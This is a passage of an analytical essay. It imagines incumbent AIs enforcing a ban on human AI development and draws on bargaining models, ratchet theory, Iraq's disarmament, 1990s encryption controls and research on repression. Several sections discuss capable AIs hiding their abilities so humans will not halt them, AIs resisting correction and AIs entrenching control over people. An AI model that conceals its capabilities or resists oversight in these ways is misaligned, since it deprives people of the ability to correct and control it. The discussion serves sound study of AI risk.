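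Mohseni also examines what happens when humans can either stop an AI from becoming more capable and independent or let it continue and bargain again later. He finds that they stop it if they expect the later deal to be worse for them than the present one, which is wasteful when some later deal could have made both sides better off. If the AI could commit to later terms in advance, humans would never stop it wastefully. In one numerical example, humans stop wastefully in 65% of the later situations he considers when the AI cares nothing for them, and in 86% when it gives their welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1. Some care can make the problem worse because it improves the present deal, which gives humans more to lose.

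In the working case, people can no longer stop the incumbents, but they might face a similar choice about whether to accept an inspection system. They may not recognise when refusing would still help. Mohseni shows that if humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, capable AIs have reason to hide their abilities, as long as they give up little by hiding them and highly capable AIs are not too common. This applies even to an AI that cares about humans, so people who caught an AI hiding its abilities would learn little about its intentions.

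Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that as an AI becomes more capable, it depends less on humans and gains bargaining power. He also assumes that human threats will matter less to the AI and that conflict will harm humans more. The first assumption is the easiest to doubt because new kinds of work for humans might keep appearing, and he accepts that the AI might then keep depending on humans.

### Leverage belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint

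An AI may depend heavily on human work without having to give much in return. In Mohseni's model, if several identical groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until the one that gets the work receives no more than it would have had without it. The rice transplanters' boycott in Sedaka failed for much the same reason.

A group has leverage over the AI only if it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of humans control what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. Even with no goodwill from the AI, they remain better off than before until it is 92% independent. When it is half independent, the other 95% already need it to care a great deal about them to avoid ending up worse off than before. But Mohseni assumes that the majority also have less bargaining power and would suffer more in a conflict. Without those two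 assumptions, they would need no goodwill at that point either.

Incumbents could treat a few essential suppliers well and deny compute to everyone else. A chipmaker with a secure contract might even support the ban. People as a whole would then have much less leverage than you would expect from the AI's total dependence on humans.

Competition among AIs would help humans, since rival AIs would bid against one another for human partners. Mohseni finds that this could raise the human share to at most the full value of human cooperation, which goes to zero as the AIs stop needing humans. Incumbents that act jointly would probably not bid against one another.

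Divisions among humans could also lead them to fight when they would do better to yield. Powell describes a government that would probably lose office if it accepted a deal but keep it if it won a war. Suppose whoever governs controls 80% of a country's resources, and the opposition gets 20%. A deal leaves the country with 0.5 but gives the government only a 30% chance of staying in power. The government can expect

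0.5 × (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.19.

War leaves the country with only 0.4 on average, but the government would have a 90% chance of staying in power if it won. It can then expect

0.4 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.30.

A human government that had promised voters never to accept inspectors might prefer war even if its country would prefer a deal.

### Would AIs that don't need humans leave them alone?

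Losing leverage hurts people only if the incumbents would use their advantage. Mohseni takes from Barnett (2024) the objection that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who want only a comfortable life would take few resources, and an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they had. Barnett's post, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, mainly argues for giving AIs legal freedoms so that they have less reason to deceive people.

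Mohseni agrees about people who want only comfort. But people who also value being able to correct the AI need it to care about them somewhat, because even an AI with limited goals has a reason to resist correction. A ban on building AI would already have taken away much of people's ability to influence what AI systems do, so comfort alone might not restore what they valued.

He also accepts that if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from humans, humans could keep their earlier standard of living even without leverage. But an AI could make them worse off without hostility or war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni compares humans to US horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

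Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the AIs' goals are limited. Mohseni claims that humans would eventually need an AI to have almost perfect concern for them, but this assumes that its goals are insatiable, which he says could be false. Incumbents that have imposed a ban have at least one reason to interfere with people they don't need, which is to stop them from building a rival. That reason weakens as people become less able to build one, which favours Barnett's view.

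Powell describes another way weakness might protect people. A state that could deter an enemy indefinitely may attack anyway because deterrence costs too much. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment. In Powell's model, if both sides are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when their combined spending on arms exceeds what war would destroy. If that spending took 25% of all resources every year and a war would destroy 20% of them, peace would be in danger. If humans gave up enough weapons and hidden laboratories to bring the combined spending down to 5%, the incumbents might have no reason to attack, although humans would also have less to bargain with.

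## When control tightens and does not loosen

Incumbents with no reason to attack a weakened humanity might still keep every restriction they had imposed. In a ratchet, control tightens step by step and does not return to its earlier level when the reason for a step has passed. A 2010 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber describes a political ratchet as a stable position that moderate effort can shift in one direction, but that nobody can shift back without breaking the mechanism.

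A restriction is a ratchet only if it outlasts the reason for it. If the incumbents limit training because a hidden laboratory could catch up with them, and one still could twenty years later, then the reason still holds and the limit is not a ratchet.

A ratchet can happen without the mutual fear that drives a spiral. The economist Robert Higgs, in *Government Growth*, traces New York City's rent controls to the Second World War, and the controls outlasted the war without landlords and officials escalating against each other out of fear. A spiral can also happen without a ratchet. Incumbents and laboratories might frighten each other into ten years of inspections and hidden chips, then find a way to verify each other's intentions and abandon both practices.

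A slippery slope is a prediction that a small first step will end somewhere bad. Someone can make it without explaining what would drive the later steps or prevent their reversal. For example, a critic might predict that a register of chips will lead to a ban on home computers. A run of unrelated decisions could make that come true, but if those in power then repealed the ban a year later, there would be no ratchet. A ratchet can also stop well short of disaster. The register and one later round of inspections could become permanent without any further controls following.

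Planned domination requires intent from the start. Incumbents that meant to take everything might do it in a day, without gradual tightening or any fear of humans. But enforcers who keep tightening control may sincerely intend each step to be the last. In hindsight, people could easily mistake a long series of these steps for a plan, because each one would have set up the next.

### When another step pays

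An enforcer has reason to take another step if it gains more than it loses by doing so. Only the enforcer's own losses count, so a check that is ruinous for human companies may be cheap for incumbents who make the companies pay for it. Higgs has made a similar point about wartime governments, which can pay drafted soldiers less than volunteers would demand without the difference appearing in their budgets.

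Suppose the first step takes 8 units of effort and each later step takes 30% less than the one before, because the enforcer can reuse its equipment and people who have already given in have less leverage. Each step would probably bring less benefit than the last, too, since the first checks catch the evaders who are easiest to find.

| Step | Cost | Benefit if it falls 20% a step | Benefit if it halves each step |
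|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.25 |

If benefits fall by 20% with each step, every step's benefit exceeds its cost, and the net gain grows at first, from 2 to 2.4 to about 2.5. If benefits halve each time, control stops after one step, because the second would bring a benefit of 5 at a cost of 5.6. If they fall by a third each time, control stops after five steps. With these starting figures, control never stops as long as benefits fall no faster than costs.

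An enforcer that looks ahead may go further than this, accepting a loss on the first step to lower the cost of later ones. If the first step cost 11, the enforcer would lose 1 by taking it. But the next two steps would cost 7.7 and 5.4 and bring benefits of 8 and 6.4, leaving the enforcer slightly ahead after the third.

The assumption that costs fall is the easiest to doubt. Watching researchers is a different job from counting chips, and it might cost far more no matter how good the chip register is. Costs seem more likely to fall when an existing kind of monitoring expands, such as when sensors are added to a network, than when a new kind begins.

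Resistance can change both the benefit and the cost of a further step. In the halving case, suppose someone finds a hidden cluster after the first step. The incumbents now expect a second step to uncover others, so its benefit rises from 5 to 7 and they take a step they would otherwise have skipped. In the 20% case, suppose the technicians who install sensors go on strike and the cost of the second step rises from 5.6 to 9. The step is still worth only 8, so control stops tightening. Sabotage could make a network more expensive to extend while also giving the incumbents more reason to extend it. It would hold control back only if it raised the cost more than the benefit.

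### Why a step might never be undone

All of this explains why control might tighten. But an enforcer could tighten control whenever doing so was worthwhile and still loosen it when the danger passed, so control would stay tight only if something else kept it that way.

One possible reason control stays tight is that the enforcer has already paid for the machinery. Suppose a sensor network costs 8 to build and 1 a year to run, and lasts ten years, for a total cost of 18. It is worth building if it brings in 3 a year, or 30 in total. If the danger then fades and the benefit drops to 1.5 a year, a new network would not be worth building, because it would bring in only 15. But the enforcer would be right to keep running the existing one, because 1.5 is still more than the running cost of 1. (Keeping a network that brought in only 0.5 a year, because it had cost so much, would be a mistake, and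 perhaps one that very capable AIs would avoid.) Machinery alone keeps control in place only until it wears out, when the enforcer has to decide again whether to pay the full price.

Organisations that depend on enforcement can last much longer. An inspectorate whose staff and budget depend on finding evaders has reason to report that some remain, and it often knows more about the subject than anyone who might check. Companies that sell tracking equipment have similar interests. This incentive may be weaker among AIs, since incumbents could reassign an AI inspector to other work without threatening its livelihood. It would be stronger for human inspectors and contractors who helped enforce the ban and had no other trade.

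The people under control may also lose skills. If 5% of the people who know how to train large models retire each year and nobody learns to replace them, only about 36% remain after twenty years. Lifting the ban then restores the right to build AI but not the ability. This makes the effects of control irreversible, but not necessarily the control itself. Lost skills might help to end a ban, because incumbents have less to fear from people who no longer know how to build a competing system. But those people would also have less bargaining power if the incumbents decided to keep the ban.

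Finally, there may be nobody left who can demand a reversal. American chip controls loosened partly because Nvidia and China had the means to press for it. People under a ban might keep their courts and parliaments and still have no way to pressure the incumbents. If monitoring then brought the incumbents even a tiny net benefit, they would have no reason to give it up.

Fewer people may also want a reversal. Higgs writes that many Americans who opposed big government as late as 1930 had changed their minds after fifteen years of depression and war. In 1946, Congress permanently committed the federal government to managing the national economy. Children who grow up under a ban on building AI might likewise see the ban as normal.

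### Crises and the growth of government

Higgs's book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), about the United States in the twentieth century, is the best-known argument that control works like a ratchet. Higgs argues that government expands suddenly in a crisis, above all in a world war or a depression, and shrinks afterwards, but not to the level it would have reached without the crisis. He is concerned more with the range of economic decisions that government controls than with how much it spends. A government can fight a war by taxing more and buying more weapons, without gaining new kinds of authority. If it fixes prices and seizes raw materials instead, agencies and court rulings remain after the war, and the public has seen such powers used.

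Spending figures seem to fit this account at first. According to a table that Higgs reproduces, British government spending rose from 12.7% of economic output in 1913 to 26.2% in 1920, and American spending rose from 7.5% to 12.1%. Neither country's share had returned to its pre-war level by 1937.

Sweden is harder to explain. Bet On It's *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who notes that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world. In the table that Higgs reproduces, Swedish spending rose only from 10.4% to 10.9% during the First World War but had reached 60.1% by 1980, when Britain's was 43%. Cowen concludes that most of the growth in government would probably have happened without war.

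Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, tested the related idea that government spending works like a ratchet, its share of the economy rising more in bad years than it falls in good ones. They found no consistent sign of this in 207 years of Swedish data or 177 years of British data. British spending did respond unevenly after 1948, but mostly because it grew quickly in good years, which is not what the ratchet predicts. The Swedish share also fell by almost 10 percentage points after its post-war peak, so even a very large government can shrink.

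This is weaker evidence against Higgs than it sounds. Durevall and Henrekson left the years around the First World War out of their tests and corrected for the Second World War as an exception, so they were mostly testing recessions. They also measured spending, but a government can gain power to search homes or fix prices without spending much. They mention an earlier study of American data from 1889 to 1995 that found lasting effects from shocks, especially after 1930. Higgs's thesis still has supporters, including Novak, whose *Endogenous Ratcheting* (2025) applies it to recent crises.

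The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), make a more basic objection to the idea that emergencies permanently expand executive power. They argue that its supporters have never identified a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling. Long-term changes in technology and population could explain the growth of executive power at least as well, and individual rights may have grown over the same period. Posner and Vermeule later added that people who support tighter security after a terrorist attack may have learned that an attack can kill thousands of people, not the hundreds they had expected. Stricter security would then be worth more than they had thought, even after the panic passed. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain power in emergencies, but thinks what matters is whether they gain more than rational legislators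 would give them.

The critics make a good case that crises do not explain most of the growth in government spending, but they do less to show that emergency powers reliably lapse. Their alternative explanations also fit a ban on human access to AI compute and research poorly. Durevall and Henrekson link much of this growth to schools, health care and other services that many citizens wanted, while people under a ban would be less likely to ask for more inspectors.

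But the working case needs a mechanism too. Worn-out machinery has to be replaced and AI inspectors can change jobs, so the strongest candidate is probably that no one is left who can insist on a reversal. Learning could also explain long-lived controls, without any ratchet. If one hidden laboratory came close to building a rival, the incumbents would have learned a lasting fact about how dangerous such laboratories can be, and they could keep strict controls for decades on that basis.

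### Hiding ability to avoid tougher terms

Economists also use the term "ratchet effect" for a different problem, first noticed in centrally planned economies. A factory that beats its target this year gets a higher target next year, so its managers hold back. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) models this for a planner who cannot promise to leave future terms unchanged. Here people respond to the prospect of tighter control by concealing what they can do. The same thing happens in offices, where typists who work fast are soon given more typing and so have a reason to slow down.

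In the model, a firm produces for two periods, and only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. If a highly productive firm reveals its ability in the first period, the planner sets terms in the second that leave it no surplus. If it imitates a less productive firm, it gives up some profit now but keeps a surplus later, so it hides its ability when that surplus is worth more than the lost profit.

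Suppose an able laboratory under a ban does permitted work, and the incumbents review its terms each year. If it passes for an ordinary laboratory, it will get easier terms next year. These are worth 5 to it if the incumbents believe that every ordinary-looking laboratory really is ordinary. They are worth only 3 if the incumbents know that able ones may be hiding among them and tighten the terms for all. If hiding costs 2, every able laboratory hides. If it costs 6, none does. If it costs 4, some hide and some do not, because hiding would be worth 5 if nobody else did it but only 3 if everyone did. (The numbers are invented, but the three outcomes are the ones Freixas and colleagues derive.)

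The effect could reach people who have never broken the ban and don't intend to. A researcher who found a more efficient training method would have reason to keep it secret if she expected the incumbents to respond by lowering the limit on computation.

A planner who could commit to future terms would do at least as well as one who could not. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners usually don't commit. A promise may not be credible, a new planner may ignore it, and new information may give the planner reason to break it. Incumbent AIs might stay in charge much longer than human planners, but nobody could hold them to a promise.

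Without commitment, the planner can still try to learn how able each firm is. It may pay more for output in the first period than it otherwise would, so that firms lose more money by holding back. It may also set terms so harsh that weaker firms stop producing, and an able firm then reveals itself by continuing. For laboratories, this could mean that the incumbents drive harmless, mediocre ones out of business to find out which of the others are capable.

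Concealment is more likely to last when both sides are patient. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, study a firm and a worker who may deal with each other indefinitely. If both are extremely patient and productive workers are rare, the worker never reveals whether they are productive. If productive workers are common, the firm dismisses the unproductive ones at the start. Laboratories able to build a rival AI would presumably be rare, which suggests lasting concealment, although human institutions may not be patient enough for the result to apply.

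Mohseni uses a similar comparison to derive his result that capable AIs hide their abilities from humans who would halt them. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to such an AI and the humans' tests detect 30% of attempts to hide. Hiding then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the AI hides if the act of hiding lowers its payoff by less than 7.

Humans also have to be willing to let weak-looking AIs continue. If they gain 4 from each AI that really is weak and lose 6 on average from each capable one, they will be willing as long as no more than about 49% of AIs are highly capable. All this is a theorem about a simple game. Mohseni cites research in which people got language models to underperform deliberately on tests, but that shows only that concealment is possible.

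The ban reverses the roles, with human laboratories hiding from AIs. If the incumbents detected 95% of attempts, a laboratory that valued continuing at 10 would gain only 0.5 on average from hiding, and many would not try. The planner in the contract model can use the gentler method of rewarding firms for showing what they can do. An enforcer that shuts down every capable laboratory has nothing to offer in exchange for honesty, so it must rely on detection or on making concealment expensive.

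Such concealment could also keep the first kind of ratchet in place. Incumbents might be willing to relax the ban once humans could no longer build a rival. But if laboratories capable of building one have learned to look ordinary, the absence of suspicious laboratories is not evidence that the danger has passed.

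## Past cases: Iraq's weapons, encryption controls and state repression

Between 1991 and 2003, UN inspectors in Iraq often found no forbidden weapons where they looked. Iraq had destroyed most of them, but many governments concluded that it was hiding them well. The ban on these weapons was followed by concealment, closer monitoring and finally an invasion. American controls on encryption in the 1990s began in a similar way, but the government eventually gave up most of them.

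### Iraq's disarmament and its first lies

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, could go anywhere to check. The Council kept the severe sanctions it had imposed over the invasion of Kuwait and would lift them only if Iraq disarmed.

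The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has studied captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi officials. In a lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) points out that the resolution did not provide for the sanctions to be lifted automatically. The Council would decide when Iraq had done enough, and several of its members had just fought a war against Iraq.

Iraq's weapons scientists advised telling the inspectors everything, since programmes with thousands of employees would be hard to hide. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the programmes, decided to declare only what foreigners already knew. At some sites, staff drove documents out the back as the inspectors arrived. One inspection team photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment useful only in a nuclear weapons programme. According to Braut-Hegghammer, the inspectors and the main governments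 on the Security Council had concluded by the end of 1991 that Iraq would always cheat and then retreat when caught, and almost nothing Iraq did later changed their minds.

Iraq was secretly destroying weapons at the same time. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. Its 2004 findings, usually called the Duelfer report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer, open with the chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*. The group judged that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year. UNSCOM's records show that it supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 other chemical munitions. But Iraq could not prove what had happened to the weapons it had destroyed in secret, and Saddam admitted after his capture that destroying them without UN supervision had been a mistake.

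The inspectors' suspicions were partly right. Iraq greatly expanded a secret biological weapons plant at Al Hakam between 1992 and 1994. According to the Duelfer report, Iraq gave up the biological programme only in late 1995, when its economy was at its weakest and officials feared that discovery would ruin their chances of ending the sanctions.

### Why disclosure did not help

When Hussein Kamil defected to Jordan in 1995, Iraq assumed he would reveal what he knew, so it admitted much more about its past weapons programmes, including that it had hidden missiles. It said it had destroyed the missiles by late 1991, which seems to have been true. The UN could not verify their destruction, trusted Iraq's statements even less, and began more intrusive inspections.

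*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how Iraqi leaders were unlikely to get sanctions lifted whether they revealed more or continued to deny. A human laboratory that disclosed ten hidden chips might have the same problem, because the incumbents could reasonably ask why it had not disclosed them before and how many others it had.

Reid Pauly puts more of the blame on the enforcers. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), he argues that a threat works only if the target believes that complying will end the punishment. His chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, finds that Iraqi leaders took the threats seriously but came to believe that no concession would bring relief. In August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had handed over all his weapons and that the Americans "didn't give you anything in exchange, not even a piece of bread". The complaint was hardly fair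 at the time, since he was still hiding the biological programme. It became fairer later in the decade, when the Clinton administration signalled that sanctions would last as long as he remained in power. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-1* notes that the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998 made his removal official American policy.

The inspections themselves also endangered Iraq. Iraqi officials feared that a list of former weapons sites would be used to choose bombing targets and that foreign intelligence services would use the inspectors as cover. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraq. Each side's precautions confirmed the other's fears, as in the spiral model, although Iraq, unlike the states in that model, wanted more than security.

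Fear of punishment for past lies explains more of the record, at least before 1998, than another common explanation, that Saddam stayed ambiguous about having banned weapons in order to deter Iran. The Duelfer report identifies Iran as his main reason for wanting such weapons again once sanctions ended, but that doesn't show he was bluffing in the meantime, and Pauly finds no new evidence that he was. Saddam also had good reason to risk a possible attack by Iran if the alternative was certain war with the United States.

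Iraq let inspectors back in in late 2002, as American troops gathered nearby. Before leaving in March 2003, they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy, but no active programme to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the main remaining questions would take months to resolve.

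By then Saddam had ordered full cooperation, but many of his subordinates disobeyed. In the lecture, Braut-Hegghammer describes ministers spending hours pleading with staff to believe the order was real. Some people had hidden centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for a new government. Even senior officials did not believe Saddam when he told them there were no weapons. If a feared dictator could not make his own officials disclose everything, full disclosure would be even harder for people under a ban, because no single government speaks for all of them. One researcher who hid something could discredit everyone who had complied.

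### When containment costs more than war

Containing Iraq involved far more than inspections. American and allied aircraft enforced no-fly zones over the north and south, and troops stayed nearby in case Iraq threatened its neighbours again. In December 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating, the inspectors left and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. No inspectors returned for almost four years, so the use of force left the two governments knowing less about Iraq's weapons than before.

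Ordinary Iraqis suffered most from the sanctions. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) argues that the sanctions worsened a humanitarian crisis and punished civilians for the crimes of a regime they could hardly influence. The sanctions also became less effective over time. From 1996, Iraq could sell oil to pay for food and other civilian goods. It exploited the arrangement by demanding kickbacks and steering contracts to countries that might help it. The Duelfer report puts Iraq's total illicit income under sanctions at more than $11 billion, most of it from separate trade deals with other governments. By the end of 1999, Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice.

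This success at evasion may have made war more likely. A chapter on the invasion in Coe's thesis, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), argues that this was a war of the kind Powell describes, in which the United States attacked because containment had come to cost more than war. As sanctions collapsed, Washington would have had to pay Iraq's neighbours to stop trading with it or enforce the restrictions alone. Meanwhile, war was becoming cheaper because years of sanctions had weakened Iraq's army while American forces improved.

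Suppose it costs 2 a year to contain a rival, and costs next year count for 95% as much as costs now. Containing the rival forever then costs 2 / (1 − 0.95) = 40. If war would cost 50, containment is cheaper. If the restrictions weaken the rival until war would cost only 30, war is cheaper. The same thing happens if war still costs 50 but the annual cost of containment rises from 2 to 3, for a total of 60. (These numbers are invented. Coe adds up the costs to both sides, and war has to end the need for containment, or the remaining cost counts against it.)

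In Coe's model, containment succeeds in making Iraq unlikely to get nuclear weapons. It also improves American chances in a war and lowers the cost of fighting one. A successful ban on building AI would have to have all three effects too. The incumbents would then have less reason to fear people, but they could also attack people at lower cost, and might do so to avoid the expense of monitoring them. AI inspectors that needed little computing power might remove this motive, because the incumbents could then keep monitoring people indefinitely at little expense.

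The estimates Coe cites do not show that containment cost more than war. Using what was known before the invasion, economists estimated that war would cost $100 billion to $870 billion and containment $300 billion to $700 billion. The midpoints are almost the same, at $485 billion and $500 billion. Another estimate for the war went as high as $2 trillion. All of these leave out diplomatic and political costs. Coe infers from the wide ranges that the beliefs of those in power determined the choice between war and containment. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the main evidence that officials thought war was cheaper is that they chose it.

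Coe also accepts that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were necessary for the war because they made the American public willing to support it. Many scholars give them a larger role. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides the debate into two schools. Writers in the security school, such as Melvyn Leffler, think American leaders sincerely feared that Iraq would give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. Writers in the hegemony school think the weapons were mainly a pretext for extending American power. One of them, Ahsan Butt, argues that the United States wanted to show its strength after the attacks and chose Iraq partly because it was weak, isolated and unpopular. If he is right, losing its leverage made Iraq a convenient target even though it posed little threat.

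In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) thinks all accounts based on rational calculation miss something important. He argues that leaders in Washington and Baghdad deceived themselves, and that standard bargaining theory leaves out both the cost of governing a country after a war and the domestic groups that wanted war. Very capable AIs might make fewer such mistakes, but they could still underestimate what it would take to run human society after breaking its governments, since nobody has done it before.

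People continued to argue over whether Iraq had been dangerous after no weapons were found. Arms Control Today reports that President Bush defended the invasion in October 2004 by saying that Saddam had kept the knowledge, materials, means and intent to make weapons. The Duelfer report gives some support to the claim about intent, since it concludes that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons after sanctions ended. But an enforcer that treats knowledge as a violation can never declare a country disarmed, and it could never clear AI researchers for the same reason.

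Iraq therefore followed much of the path from evasion to coercion. Concealment led to closer inspection, and disarmament and sanctions made the country easier to invade. But the controls on Iraq were weakening when the war began, and without the attacks of September 2001 the United States might have let them weaken further. Iraq had also invaded two neighbours and used chemical weapons, so its enemies had better reason to fear it than incumbents would have to fear peaceful humans at the start of a ban.

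### Encryption as a weapon of war

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. For much of the Cold War it mattered mainly to armies and spies, and the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. In the early 1990s, the government readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long.

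The controls denied strong encryption to foreigners, but they also affected Americans, because companies didn't want to make separate versions for home and export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. US Customs investigated him for three years before prosecutors dropped the case in 1996.

Printed code was harder to control. In 1994, the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book of encryption programs but refused to let him export a disk containing the same programs. Supporters of PGP used this gap by publishing its source code as books. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages and rebuilt the program legally. People often evaded the controls publicly, sometimes to test the law.

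The government also tried to keep its ability to listen to encrypted calls. In April 1993, the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency. Two government bodies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Using the chip was voluntary, but officials hoped that government purchases would make it a standard.

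Every call encrypted with the Clipper chip carried a block of data that let investigators identify the chip and recover the key. The receiving chip refused calls without a valid block, but it checked validity with a code of only 16 bits. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try fake blocks until one passed, and then have strong encryption that the government could not open. With 65,536 possible codes, this took less than an hour on average. Few people wanted a phone with a government key in it, and in a Time/CNN poll that year, 80% of Americans opposed the plan. The chip was effectively defunct by 1996.

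From the end of 1996, the government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that gave investigators access to keys. In 1997, the FBI director asked Congress for similar access to encryption sold inside the United States. One House committee approved a version of this, and another rejected it. If it had passed, controls first aimed at foreign armies would also have covered Americans' private messages.

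Congress never passed it. The government eased the export rules again in 1998, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review.

### What stopped the tightening, and who would have it under a ban

Commercial interest was probably the most important factor. Internet shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that were not bound by the controls. By 1999, more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to loosen the rules. Continued control would have damaged an industry the government wanted to help, so going further would have done more harm than good. Human companies might complain as much about a ban on training AI, but the incumbents would not depend on them for taxes or campaign money. The incumbents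 might even gain customers, since people who could not build AI would have to use theirs.

Foreign suppliers made the encryption controls look pointless. A George Washington University survey in 1999 found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. A joint AI ban by the incumbents would leave no such outside suppliers. Encryption was also much easier to copy than a large AI model would be to train, since anyone with a home computer could run PGP, so the comparison works better for a ban on research than for one on compute.

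Court challenges helped loosen the encryption controls, but less decisively than people often suppose. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the Constitution, and a federal appeals court agreed in May 1999. But the appeals court withdrew its opinion a few months later to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before any final ruling. Karn lost his own case in a lower court. The lawsuits probably made the controls riskier for the government to defend, but other pressures also pushed it to loosen them. If humans were denied AI compute and research, courts would have authority only over the humans who helped enforce the ban.

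Americans who disliked the Clipper chip and employees of software companies could also vote, which kept the dispute open even while the government was winning. People in the working case would be able to vote only for their own governments. They would have to turn those votes into leverage over the incumbents, perhaps by getting their governments to withhold electricity or repairs.

The reversal was also incomplete. A 1994 law requiring telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap stayed in force. After the government lost the argument over openly built-in access, its intelligence agencies kept looking for access in other ways. Documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 described a large secret programme to defeat or weaken commercial encryption.

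Some effects of the 1990s encryption rules also persisted by accident. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many web browsers and servers into using weak "export-grade" keys that programmers had included to comply with those rules. The weakness had lasted 15 years after the main restrictions ended, without anyone in government needing to defend it.

### What repression does to later dissent

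Political scientists have studied how states and their opponents respond to each other across much larger numbers of cases. Davenport (2007) reviewed decades of this research in *State Repression and Political Order* and found that governments almost always respond to serious dissent with repression, a result so consistent across countries and methods that he called it the law of coercive responsiveness. Findings on how repression affects dissent are mixed. It sometimes reduces dissent, sometimes increases it, and sometimes seems to do neither.

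The law that governments respond to dissent with repression is less certain than it looks. A government may arrest organisers because it expects a protest, and if the protest then never happens, data on visible protests will miss this repression. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (Ritter and Conrad, 2016) tries to avoid this problem by using rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but gives officials no separate reason to repress. It finds no reliable effect of protest on repression. This suggests that governments do much of their repressing before a protest begins, but it does not show that they ignore dissent.

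The effect of repression on dissent is hard to measure for a similar reason. Governments repress most where they expect trouble, so repressed places would often be more rebellious anyway. Two studies of wars avoided this problem by using events that were close to random.

Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) examined Russian artillery fire on villages in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Much of the shelling had no military logic, so he could compare shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24% relative to the others over the following three months.

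*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) found the opposite in Vietnam. American planners used a computer to score each hamlet's security, and hamlets with lower scores were more likely to be bombed. The scores were rounded, so two hamlets with almost identical scores before rounding could face very different amounts of bombing. Going from no bombing to the average amount made it 27 percentage points more likely that a communist guerrilla squad was active in the hamlet.

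These were bombardments of civilians in wartime, far harsher than inspecting a laboratory, and the studies measured different things over different periods. But both used careful designs, so bad statistics alone probably do not explain why their findings conflict. The effect of repression may depend partly on whether people still fear the government. *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) studied Ukrainian communities that had suffered in Stalin's famine of the 1930s. Those hit hardest were more obedient to Moscow while it could credibly punish them again, and more hostile when it could not. Incumbents with a secure hold on power might therefore see little open resistance to harsh measures but a great deal if their hold weakened, which would give them another reason not to relax their control.

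The effect of repression also seems to depend on its timing. Christopher Sullivan's *Undermining Resistance* (2016), which used the secret files of Guatemala's National Police, found that repressing people who were quietly organising tended to reduce later dissent, while repressing open protest tended to provoke more. Governments can only target organisers they have identified, so this finding gives them a reason to monitor people who have not yet done anything.

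### Digital surveillance and prevention

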